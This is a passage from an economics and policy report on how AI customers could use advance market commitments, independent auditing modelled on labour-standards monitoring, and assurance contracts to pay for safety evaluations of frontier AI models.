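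The largest difference between RE100 and an AI safety pledge may be cost. According to the Japanese ministry's guide, about 40% of respondents in RE100's 2021 report said that buying renewable electricity had lowered their costs. Members struggle more where it is expensive or hard to get, which is the obstacle they name most often. A safety examination might save customers some duplicated checking, but it would rarely make a model cheaper. For most members, keeping an AI safety pledge would be more like buying renewable power in South Korea than in a country where it saves them money.

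## Advance market commitments: paying for something that does not yet exist

RE100 members can buy renewable electricity because somebody already generates it. If nobody yet sells the product buyers want, a public pledge may not persuade a supplier to develop it. An advance market commitment is stronger because it requires buyers to pay if a suitable product arrives. Governments and charities used one to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, and a group made up mostly of technology companies has adapted the idea to buy carbon removal.

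### Why suppliers want the promise in advance

The organisers first specify the product they want, such as a vaccine that protects against certain strains of a bacterium. They set a price, or an amount they will add to what ordinary buyers pay, and decide how many units they will pay for. They also name who will judge whether a product meets the specification. Then they sign a contract that suppliers can enforce.

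Suppose a company would have to spend $500 million to develop a vaccine and build a factory, after which each dose would cost $1 to make. A government wants 100 million doses and values each at $8, so the project is worth $700 million before the upfront costs and $200 million after them. But once the factory exists, the company is better off accepting any price above $1 than selling nothing. If it expects the two sides to split the difference and agree on $4.50, it will not start, because it would earn $350 million over its production costs and lose $150 million overall.

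Economists call this a hold-up problem. The company invests only if

(p − c) × q ≥ F

where p is the price it expects, c is the production cost per dose, q is the number of doses and F is the cost of development and the factory. Here p has to be at least $6. If the government commits to $6.50 before the company invests, the company makes $50 million and the government gets doses worth $800 million for $650 million.

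In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) present the first formal analysis of this logic. In their model, a donor bargains on behalf of a poor country after the supplier has invested. They find that the best design depends heavily on how far development has progressed. A company with only a laboratory idea needs a reward large enough to cover the risk of failure, while a company with a nearly finished vaccine mostly needs a reason to build enough capacity.

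The judge has to be independent of the buyers as well as the supplier. Buyers who controlled the judge could reject a good product, or threaten to, and the hold-up problem would return.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the 2000s they killed hundreds of thousands of people a year, mostly in poor countries. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (Pinsent, 2024) reports that in 2007 governments and philanthropists pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines through Gavi, an alliance that buys them for those countries.

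Suppliers signed ten-year contracts that capped the ordinary price at $3.50 a dose. The donors added $3.50 to each of the early doses, so a supplier could receive $7. A supplier's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it promised to deliver. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could earn up to $225 million in subsidies. It would use that up in a little over two years and then have to keep supplying at no more than $3.50. Over ten years it would receive at most $4.25 a dose on average.

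Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, describe this as an exchange in which donors pay a premium for the first doses and companies agree to a long-term supply at more sustainable prices. Without the later price ceiling, a company could have taken the subsidy and then raised its price.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2020, companies had developed three vaccines and health workers had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. If the commitment were responsible for all of those lives saved, the donors would have paid about $2,100 per life, on top of the ordinary price of the vaccine.

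The commitment probably does not deserve all the credit. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer were already developing broader ones for rich countries. The commitment may have done more to get factories built and doses delivered than to get vaccines invented. Pinsent reports an estimate that it brought the vaccines forward by about five years. If half of the children would have received a vaccine anyway, and the benefits were evenly spread, the donors saved 350,000 lives at about $4,300 each, which would still be a very good use of money.

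Nobody ran an experiment that could show how many children would have gone without. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of an outside evaluation of the 2020 paper, recommends further checks on how robust the paper's estimates are. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also study the similar purchase guarantees that the American government gave Covid-19 vaccine makers. They find such commitments very promising but think other policies are needed alongside them.

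### Frontier's contracts for carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for instance underground. Everyone shares the benefit, so few companies have a selfish reason to pay. In April 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier, an organisation that buys carbon removal for its members, with $925 million in commitments, according to ESG Today's *Carbon Removal Buyers Group Frontier Announces First $53 Million Offtake Agreement*.

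A member commits at least $10 million before 2030 and pays Frontier an annual fee of 1.5% of that commitment, according to Frontier's *How to participate*. All members pay the same price per tonne. Frontier's staff and outside experts examine each supplier, visit its site and write a report for the members. Each member then signs its own contract with the supplier, and Frontier's *Apply for offtake* says these contracts differ only in volume.

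Frontier makes two kinds of purchase. In a prepurchase, buyers pay a young company before it has removed any carbon, and they may lose their money. In an offtake agreement, they commit to a larger volume but pay only on delivery. Frontier's *Request for prepurchase proposals* (2024) puts prepurchases at $500,000 and offtakes at roughly $10 million to $50 million. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns biological waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, received a prepurchase in 2024. Frontier (2025) reports that NULIFE had delivered more than half of the prepurchased volume when it signed a $44.2 million offtake for 122,000 tonnes the following year.

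The offtake contract contains most of the parts of an advance market commitment. *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* (Bebbington, 2024) explains that the contract fixes the price and volume and describes the project in detail, down to the energy source or the type of plant waste. An outside credit issuer verifies each tonne. Buyers can leave only in a few circumstances, such as when the supplier becomes insolvent or fails to deliver a minimum quantity, because a bank will not lend against a promise that the buyer can easily escape. The supplier has much more freedom. If it acts in good faith but its technology fails, it usually loses the contract but owes no damages.

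Frontier may turn down a company that meets its criteria because it has already bought enough of that type of carbon removal. The original $925 million was therefore a commitment to spend, but a supplier without a signed contract could not claim any of it by building something that worked. This lets Frontier learn as it goes, but it gives less assurance to companies that have not yet been chosen.

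By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted to pay $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes of carbon removal, or roughly $370 a tonne, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, about 5% of the total, and nearly 70% of that had come since November 2025. Many of the undelivered tonnes are not due for years, but some suppliers are late. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) blames slow verification, trouble keeping hardware working at larger scale and long waits for storage sites.

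Prices have not clearly fallen. Frontier's first offtake, with Charm Industrial in 2023, cost about $473 a tonne, while the NULIFE deal cost about $362. Both companies store carbon as oil, but they use different raw materials. *Voluntary demand for CDR* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports that across the wider market, the average price of removal by this method rose from $337 in 2024 to $362 in 2025. The average for removal by machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air rose from $315 to $593. These averages rest on few public deals, so much of the change could be due to different suppliers disclosing their prices.

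In June 2026 Frontier added $915 million, bringing its total to $1.8 billion. *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (Frontier, 2026) lists Anthropic among the buyers, so at least one frontier AI company has experience of this kind of commitment. The new money will mostly pay for 10 to 15 larger bets, with contracts of eight to ten years. Frontier will favour places where it expects government policy to cover the cost of carbon removal after its contracts expire.

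### What happened when Microsoft slowed down

Frontier is a small part of the market it set out to create. By April 2026, Microsoft had bought 78.5% of all disclosed tonnes of long-lasting carbon removal (Rink, *Durable CDR Market Update*, 2026). Its purchases totaled more than 36.4 million tonnes, about twenty times Frontier's total (S&P Global, *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization*, 2026). Frontier notes that there were about a dozen carbon-removal companies when it began and that there are now hundreds. Microsoft's purchases probably explain a good deal of that growth, but nobody has separated their effect from Frontier's.

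Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported on 11 April that Microsoft employees had told several developers that purchases were on hold, in one case for financial reasons. Three days later, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer told S&P Global that the programme had not ended and that the company sometimes adjusts its pace. Microsoft kept buying. EnkiAI's *DAC Market Dynamics, Microsoft's 52 Mt Portfolio, Bio Circ Deal*, a blog post from a market-analysis vendor, lists a 650,000-tonne deal in May. Servan's *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (2026) reports that the company agreed in June to buy about 37,000 tonnes from India's Alt Carbon.

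Signed contracts fared better in the slowdown than those still under negotiation. Microsoft shelved contracts it was negotiating with at least three developers, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). A sustainability executive at another company told S&P Global that signed deals had largely gone ahead, some of them late. Still, one developer was advised to check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to cut it off.

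An AI coalition with one dominant member would have the same weakness. If that member supplied four-fifths of the money and could leave before signing, a toolmaker would be foolish to invest based on the other members' promises.

### Pooled tenders

In an advance market commitment, buyers must set a price before they know what the product will cost. A pooled tender avoids this by combining several buyers' orders and inviting suppliers to bid. The Zero Emission Maritime Buyers Alliance, a group of companies that ship goods by sea, ran one for low-emission freight. In 2024 it chose the shipping line Hapag-Lloyd, which offered to run ships on biomethane made from waste. Because the members pooled their orders, none had to order enough freight on its own to justify the fuel.

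Governments also use competitive bidding for carbon removal. Sweden is allocating more than €3 billion through reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price, according to WRI's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*. Sweden will pay the winners over 15 years for the carbon they remove.

Bidding works best when several suppliers can already make the product or are close to it. Because there are only three or four leading AI companies, a tender for a safer frontier model might attract one bid, and that bidder could charge almost any price. A tender for evaluation services would probably attract more competition.

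### What an AI commitment could buy

There seems to be no detailed published proposal for an advance market commitment for AI safety. The nearest thing is a June 2024 comment on Pinsent's summary, in which a reader mentions a group thinking about one for "AI Safety" credits and invites collaborators. PECC, a Pacific economic cooperation body, argues more generally that tools for overseeing and auditing AI need "market-shaping policies" to mature. A coalition would have to work out most of the design itself.

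The table gives three products it could try to specify.

| Product | Possible specification | Possible judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | An outside evaluator with internal data examines it before release | A government AI institute or a panel of auditors | The AI company controls access |
| Verification tool | It confirms a stated fact about training without exposing the model | Laboratories that test it on models with known histories | AI companies could refuse to install it |
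| Secure hardware | It keeps a model safe from a skilled team of attackers for a set period | A separate team of hired attackers | Someone may find a new attack after it passes |

The evaluated model is the easiest to specify, but it fits the theory least well. A frontier AI company would train and sell the model anyway, so it does not depend on the coalition to recover its investment. It mainly needs to know that somebody will pay for the evaluation. A small company building a verification tool faces a more serious hold-up problem. It may have only a few possible customers, all of them much larger, and they could push its price down once it had paid to develop the tool.

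Vaccines have an advantage over all three products because regulators already know how to test a vaccine, while there is little agreement on how to judge a safety evaluation of an AI model. Suppliers will meet a loose specification cheaply, but a very precise one could be obsolete before anyone finishes the product. Frontier's contracts let the parties update the measurement rules during the agreement while the price and volume stay fixed. An AI coalition could copy this, as long as buyers could not unilaterally make the test harder after a supplier had invested.

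The necessary premium depends on how much the members spend. If a hundred customers each spend $2.2 million a year, the average for Anthropic's large customers, they would have to pay about 14% more for a year to cover the $30 million examination in the earlier example. A thousand such customers would have to pay about 1.4% more. If the company released three models a year and each needed its own examination, these premiums would triple.

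Developers need a larger reward for a new tool because it may fail. Suppose a tool costs $40 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of meeting the specification. A developer that cares only about its average return needs a profit of at least $160 million if it succeeds. That would cost a thousand members $160,000 each, or about 7% of a member's annual AI spending. They would pay nothing if every attempt failed. The developer would need more if it expected to share the reward with rivals. Many small firms could not wait years for payment. A few prepurchases could help them start, but members would lose the money spent on tools that failed.

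### Paying for safety instead of threatening to leave

A premium works even when a supplier could easily replace the coalition's members. Suppose members spend $200 million a year on a model, the supplier's margin is 85%, and it could replace 90% of the sales it would lose if they left. Their departure would cost the supplier only $17 million in profit, so it would refuse a $30 million examination to keep them. A 20% premium would pay it $40 million regardless of how many other customers it has, so it would accept the examination.

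An advance commitment can also be easier to believe than a threat to leave, because a supplier can sue buyers who break a binding contract. Members keep using the model they prefer in the meantime. The commitment also lets newcomers compete, because a company with no existing sales to lose can still earn the reward.

The disadvantage is that members have to pay when the plan works, whereas a successful threat to leave costs them very little because the supplier gives in and nobody leaves. If AI companies learn that customers will pay for safety work, they may also put off work they would otherwise have done for free.

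The coalition would also be giving money to the companies whose conduct it wants to change. A premium that only covered the cost of an examination would leave little profit, and $40 million is about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A more ambitious condition, such as a delay that cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's profit on its sales, would require about $1.4 billion in compensation, more than twice what Frontier's buyers have contracted in four years. Even if customers could raise that much, the company could spend it on training its next model.

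A coalition can avoid some of this by paying independent evaluators and toolmakers directly. The money would support businesses that have an interest in better checking, and any tool they built would be available to every buyer. AI companies would still have to agree to use the tool, so the coalition might need to make its use a condition of further purchases.

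## The Fair Labor Association: supplier standards monitored with the buyers' money

If a coalition pays evaluators to examine AI models, it needs a reason to believe what they report. Clothing brands have faced the same problem for about thirty years. The Fair Labor Association (FLA) inspects factories partly with money from the brands that buy from them. Bad findings embarrass those brands, so critics suspect that the FLA goes easy on them.

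### How the association works

In the 1990s, American campaigners publicised low pay and forced overtime in the foreign factories that made clothes for famous brands. The brands could deny responsibility because other companies owned the factories. According to the Fair Labor Association (2023), President Bill Clinton convened the Apparel Industry Partnership in 1996. It brought companies together with unions and human rights groups to agree on a code of conduct. The unions pulled out in 1998, mainly over the code's contents. The others went ahead, and the Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999) set conditions for company membership and rules on the independence of outside monitors.

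Universities joined because they license their names and logos to clothing makers. By 2023 the FLA included more than 150 universities, more than 60 companies and 12 civil-society organisations. The board has an independent chair and six seats each for companies, universities, and labour and civil-society groups, so the companies cannot outvote everyone else. The Fair Labor Association's *Board of Directors* page lists people from Nike, adidas and Patagonia among the company members, as well as people from textile unions in Turkey and Pakistan, so organised labour has partly returned.

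NYU Stern's *The Fair Labor Association* explains that a company that joins promises to apply FLA's code, which draws on international labour and human rights standards. Assessors visit some of the company's factories, interview workers and review pay and time records. FLA publishes the findings, the company and the factory agree on a plan to fix the problems, and FLA later checks whether they were fixed. If FLA is satisfied with the company's own system for finding and fixing problems, it accredits that system.

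Accreditation is therefore weak evidence of conditions at any particular factory. If a brand buys from 400 factories and assessors visit 20, workers in the other 380 depend on the brand's own inspections, which FLA has judged mostly from the outside.

### The inspection of Foxconn

Apple joined FLA in January 2012, after a year of growing criticism of Foxconn, the company that assembled most of its phones and tablets. About two weeks later, the *New York Times* published an exposé of 70-hour weeks and worker suicides (Kuttner 2013). In February the head of FLA toured Foxconn and called its facilities "first class", before FLA had finished its investigation.

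The investigation covered three factories, two in Shenzhen and one in Chengdu. Assessors spent more than 3,000 staff hours inside, according to FLA's announcement, reproduced in Backer (2012), *Fair Labor Association Investigation Report on Apple Inc.'s Foxconn Supplier Labor Practices*. They inspected the buildings, compared payroll with time records, and interviewed hundreds of workers and managers, some of them away from the factory.

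The FLA also ran a three-week survey in February and March. About 35,500 workers took part, according to GoodElectronics' *Investigation into Apple supplier Foxconn confirms abusive labour conditions*. The FLA's *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report* puts the number of people on Apple's production lines at 288,800, based on Foxconn data. But the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour rights group, gives a figure close to 180,000 in *Controversy surrounds Foxconn investigation* (2012).

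The FLA published its report at the end of March. Employees often worked more than 60 hours a week, in breach of Chinese law, and the assessors also found problems with overtime pay and several safety risks, according to CDRinfo's *Independent Investigation Uncovers Significant Issues On Apple Assembly Line*. Foxconn and Apple agreed to a long list of corrections. The most important was a promise to bring working hours within the Chinese legal limit by July 2013 without cutting workers' pay.

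In August 2012 FLA reported that the plan was going well. The Economic Policy Institute's *Polishing Apple*, by Nova and Shapiro, argued that FLA had given Apple and Foxconn too much credit. Nova was not a neutral critic, because he ran the Worker Rights Consortium, a rival monitor. But later results partly supported the critics. In December 2013 FLA found that Foxconn had completed nearly every item on the list, but that many of its employees still worked more overtime than the law allowed.

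Labour groups had objected to the inspection from the start. The Economic Policy Institute's *Who's guarding Apple's Foxconn chicken coop?* questioned its independence because Apple had commissioned it and contributed heavily to the FLA. GoodElectronics welcomed the investigation but thought the FLA had misunderstood the causes of the problems and proposed weak remedies. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Analysis of Fair Labor Association (FLA) investigative report on labour practices* (2012) accepted that the report had confirmed many violations of labour law.

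The FLA published damaging findings about one of its richest members, but it would have struggled to do otherwise. The *New York Times* had already described the long hours, and few people would have believed a clean report. Most inspections don't follow a newspaper investigation. Researchers have to compare many audits to learn whether money affects what inspectors report in those cases.

### What happens when the inspected company chooses its auditor

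The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

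Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old rules and randomly assigned each of the others an auditor, whom they paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

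Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for smoke and dust, but when the engineers measured the same plants, only 41% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest firms.

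Plants with the reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raised this figure, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. These polluters had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. A coalition that gets honest reports but never acts on them shouldn't expect the same response from suppliers.

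Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had a separate effect.

### What happens when the buyer pays

Unlike a Gujarat auditor, the FLA gets its corporate money from buyers, not from the factories it inspects. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides some evidence on whether this helps. It uses nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, and compares audits of the same supplier to account for some factories being worse than others.

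Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded about 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Teams with both men and women recorded 7% more than all-male teams, and each additional training course was associated with another 0.14 violations. Auditors found slightly more problems on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

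These effects are much smaller than the changes in Gujarat. One reason could be that buyers don't always want bad news either. A brand that needs 50,000 shirts by September may prefer not to learn in August that the factory is unsafe. Short and colleagues had no second measurement to show how many violations the auditors missed, so buyer-funded audits could be somewhat better than supplier-funded ones and still miss many of them.

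In 2012, auditors certified that the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi met SA8000, a labour standard created by a respected nonprofit. Within weeks, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both prohibited by the standard, trapped some of them. The fire shows that auditors could miss, or fail to report, hazards that were easy to see, though one disaster can't show how often certificates are wrong.

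### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It began with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

The Accord is a contract between brands and unions, and the unions can take a brand to arbitration if it breaks its promises. Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020) reports that the brands agreed to make their suppliers admit the Accord's engineers and complete repairs by set deadlines. The brands also agreed to help factories pay for the repairs, through higher prices, loans or direct payments, and to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them.

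Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the programme, and factory owners had none. The engineers published their reports, with photographs of the hazards and a deadline for each repair. *Bangladesh blowback* (Brown, 2014) reports that the inspections had led to the temporary evacuation of a dozen factories by June 2014.

WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017) reports that by May 2017 inspectors had identified more than 122,000 safety violations, and factories had fixed or reported fixing 77% of the hazards from the first round of inspections. Only 65 factories had finished all their repairs, with a year left in the original agreement. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* later reported that inspectors had found more than 140,000 violations across more than 1,600 factories and that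 the factories had fixed most of these violations.

These numbers show that the inspectors were willing to record problems, but not what would have happened without the Accord, since the government and other brands were also under pressure to act. The best experiment concerns the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate programme in which American brands made weaker commitments. Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety* summarises a trial in 84 factories, at some of which the Alliance enforced a legal requirement for safety committees. The share of committees that had ever assessed their factory's risks rose from about 15% to nearly 60%, and more workers regularly wore protective gear. Wages and employment did not fall, but badly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers grew less satisfied.

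Results from studies of the whole industry are more mixed. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, compared garment workers with workers in industries with similar trends before the Rana Plaza collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose at first, but three years after the collapse they had fallen by an estimated 20%. These estimates include the effects of everything that followed the collapse, including a higher minimum wage, so they don't show whether the Accord caused either change.

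Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, estimate that by 2016 Bangladesh had a third fewer garment factories and 28% fewer garment jobs than it would otherwise have had. Bossavie and colleagues found no noticeable fall in the total number of garment workers. Both findings could be right if the industry stopped growing when it would otherwise have continued, but the size of the loss then depends on a guess about how fast it would have grown.

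The factories seem to have paid most of the costs. Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025), in *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, compared 179 firms in the two programmes with 143 outside them and found that the programmes raised labour productivity but not profits or access to markets. Brands had promised financial help, but none of the managers in a survey described on LSE Blogs reported receiving loans or other assistance with repairs. The prices brands paid Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, according to Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*. Brands could apparently evade their duty to help with costs much more easily than their duty to drop a supplier that refused repairs.

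Brands have kept renewing the agreement. In September 2026 its successor, the International Accord, announced that it had a record 300 signatories, which buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Accord binds only brands that sign it, and IndustriALL, one of the global unions behind it, reports that four brands with suppliers in Pakistan, including Hugo Boss, do not intend to join the programme there.

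The inspections in Bangladesh have become less independent of the industry, at least on paper. The RMG Sustainability Council has run them since 2020. Its *Monthly Report September 2025* (2025) describes the council as a joint initiative of Bangladeshi industry, global brands and unions, so factory owners now help oversee their own inspectors.

### Keeping AI evaluators independent

An AI coalition could copy most of the Gujarat system. It would choose the evaluator and pay a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever the evaluator found. Developers could contribute to the fund as long as they had no say over who received the money. The fee has to cover the evaluator's full costs, or evaluators will be tempted to skip the expensive tests. Existing AI evaluators would also need a right to see developers' internal data, rather than relying on whatever access each developer chooses to give.

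A second team should repeat part of the examination, and the first team should not know in advance which part. If the evaluators' fees were $5 million, repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1 million, so a thousand members would pay $6,000 each. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model so that both teams tested the same version.

Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy because two competent teams may find different faults in the same AI model, whereas two readings from the same chimney should match. If the coalition paid teams to agree, a team that found something unusual might leave it out. It would be safer to look into each disagreement and stop hiring evaluators who repeatedly missed serious faults.

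Random assignment would also achieve less than it did in Gujarat. With only a few leading developers and not many evaluators qualified to examine them, an evaluator can expect to examine the same developer again. The coalition could bar evaluators from doing other paid work for developers. It could also rotate staff, but not all at once, because a new team might need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Short and colleagues found only a 4% difference for returning auditors, so keeping one or two experienced people is probably worth it.

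The coalition should publish every report by a fixed date, with a list of what the developer refused to show. The Accord could publish a photograph of a blocked staircase without increasing the danger, but a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals. For faults in safeguards, the evaluator could publish a general description and a repair deadline, then release the details once the developer had fixed the problem.

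Members would also need a binding duty to act when a developer missed the deadline. Dropping a developer would be harder for them than dropping a factory was for the brands in Bangladesh, which had thousands of others to choose from. The first penalty could therefore be a freeze on new spending, followed by gradual withdrawal if the developer still refused to comply. Members could not judge compliance only by counting completed tasks, since Foxconn finished almost its whole list without reducing overtime to the legal limit.

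Unions gave workers a say in how the Accord's inspectors worked, but the people whom an AI model might harm have no equivalent organisation. A coalition could reserve seats on the monitor's board for hospitals, consumer groups and independent security researchers, with enough votes to stop the coalition's members from weakening an examination. Otherwise the monitor would answer only to customers who want to keep using the models it examines.

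## Conditional pledges and the problem of free-riding

A company that fully approves of a coalition's plans may still decide not to join. It may fear that too few others will join and that its sacrifice will be wasted. Or it may choose to free-ride, expecting the coalition to succeed without it so that it can enjoy the benefit while others bear the burden. A contract can remove the fear of a wasted sacrifice fairly easily, but free-riding is much harder to prevent.

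*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) separates free-riding from the fear that others won't contribute, using the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while everyone else stays home loses 100. If everyone else works, a resident gains 950 by staying home and 900 by helping. Suppose nobody in the town would knowingly free-ride, but nobody knows this about the others. They may all still stay home, because none of them wants to work on a dike that won't be finished.

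### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge. In Tabarrok's story, the mayor could announce that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. Nobody then risks wasting effort, but residents can still stay home and hope that others turn up.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed neighbours who can each offer any amount towards a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and otherwise returns the money. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If neither offers anything, neither has a reason to start, because buying the light alone would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never help to buy the light. Once both offer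 more than 0.4, each gains by covering any remaining gap, because doing so takes a total offer of less than 0.6. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that a group always buys a light worth more than it costs, provided that people avoid such pointless offers and allow for small mistakes by others.

The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. It also assumes that people can adjust their offers, whereas a company usually either joins a coalition or doesn't.

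### The choice facing ten companies

Suppose ten companies want a supplier to admit an independent evaluator, and each values this condition at $800,000. Joining costs each member $500,000, for its share of the evaluator's fees and the work of preparing to switch suppliers. The supplier will agree if eight companies join, so the pledges bind only if at least eight companies make them. The table shows what one company gains, in units of $100,000, depending on how many of the other nine pledge.

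| Other companies that pledge | It pledges under a plain assurance contract | It pledges and would receive 1 if the drive failed | It doesn't pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Under a plain assurance contract, zero pledges is a stable outcome because no company gains by pledging alone, so the coalition may never start. Exactly eight pledges is also stable. A member that left would end the coalition and get 0 instead of 3, while an outsider that joined would get 3 instead of 8. Nine or ten pledges would not be stable, because any one member could leave and still get the benefit.

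In a dominant assurance contract, which Tabarrok introduced, a sponsor also pays those who pledged if too few others do. With a payment of 1, a company that expects the drive to fail has a reason to pledge, since it will collect 1 instead of nothing, so an outcome in which nobody joins is no longer stable. Once there are seven pledges, another company will want to become the eighth and get 3. If no company chooses at random, the only stable outcome is exactly eight members, and the sponsor pays nothing. Two companies still free-ride, each gaining 8 while each member gains 3.

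The contract doesn't determine which two companies can hold out. There are 45 possible pairs, and if the companies can't agree on one, too many may hold out. Suppose each company decides separately and pledges with the same probability, set so that none would do better by always pledging or always refusing. Under the plain contract, each would pledge about 66% of the time and the drive would succeed about 29% of the time. The payment raises these figures to 73% and 48%, which is a large improvement for a small sum, but the drive would still fail slightly more often than it succeeded.

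Now suppose the pledges bind only if all ten companies sign, and the sponsor still pays each signer 1 if any company refuses. If the other nine sign, a company gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the company gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is its best choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls the contract dominant. Nobody can free-ride, because nobody gets the benefit unless everyone signs. The failure payment can be tiny as long as it is more than the cost of signing.

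A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if even one party refuses, though. One reader of a LessWrong forum post, *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, would not trust such a contract to stop an asteroid, because somebody is bound to refuse for an obscure reason. An AI company could also use discounts to persuade members to refuse. To defeat a coalition that needs all ten members, it would have to offer one of them a discount worth slightly more than 3, or $300,000. If the coalition needs only eight of the ten, the company would have to win over three members, for slightly more than $900,000 in total. Either would cost it far less than the $30 million examination in the earlier example.

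### Refunds and bonuses in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports experiments with 280 students at Purdue University. Each group of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student and about 600 to an average group, but students knew only their own figure. They could see the running total and add money at any time, but could not withdraw it. If the group fell short, everyone got a refund plus, in some versions, a bonus of 20% of what they had offered.

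| Terms if the drive failed | Drives that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed drives |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and a 20% bonus on money offered in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

In the failed drives, about 22% of students gave nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8% when there was one. The early bonus did slightly better than the bonus for all contributions, but the difference could be due to chance. The early bonus clearly cost less, averaging about 13 per drive instead of 21. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds, and some groups then fell just short. Drives also succeeded less often in later rounds under all three sets of terms, which is discouraging for a coalition that would have to renew its pledges.

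The same three economists have since run an experiment closer to the ten-company case. Owners chose whether to sell their assets to a project that needed several of them, and those who held out could earn more. Tabarrok's blog post *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often groups reached the threshold, a slightly larger improvement than the rise from 29% to 48% in the example.

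Refunds on their own may matter less than the theory suggests. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found that almost all their groups reached the threshold and that automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. In their game, however, contributions did some good even when a group missed the threshold.

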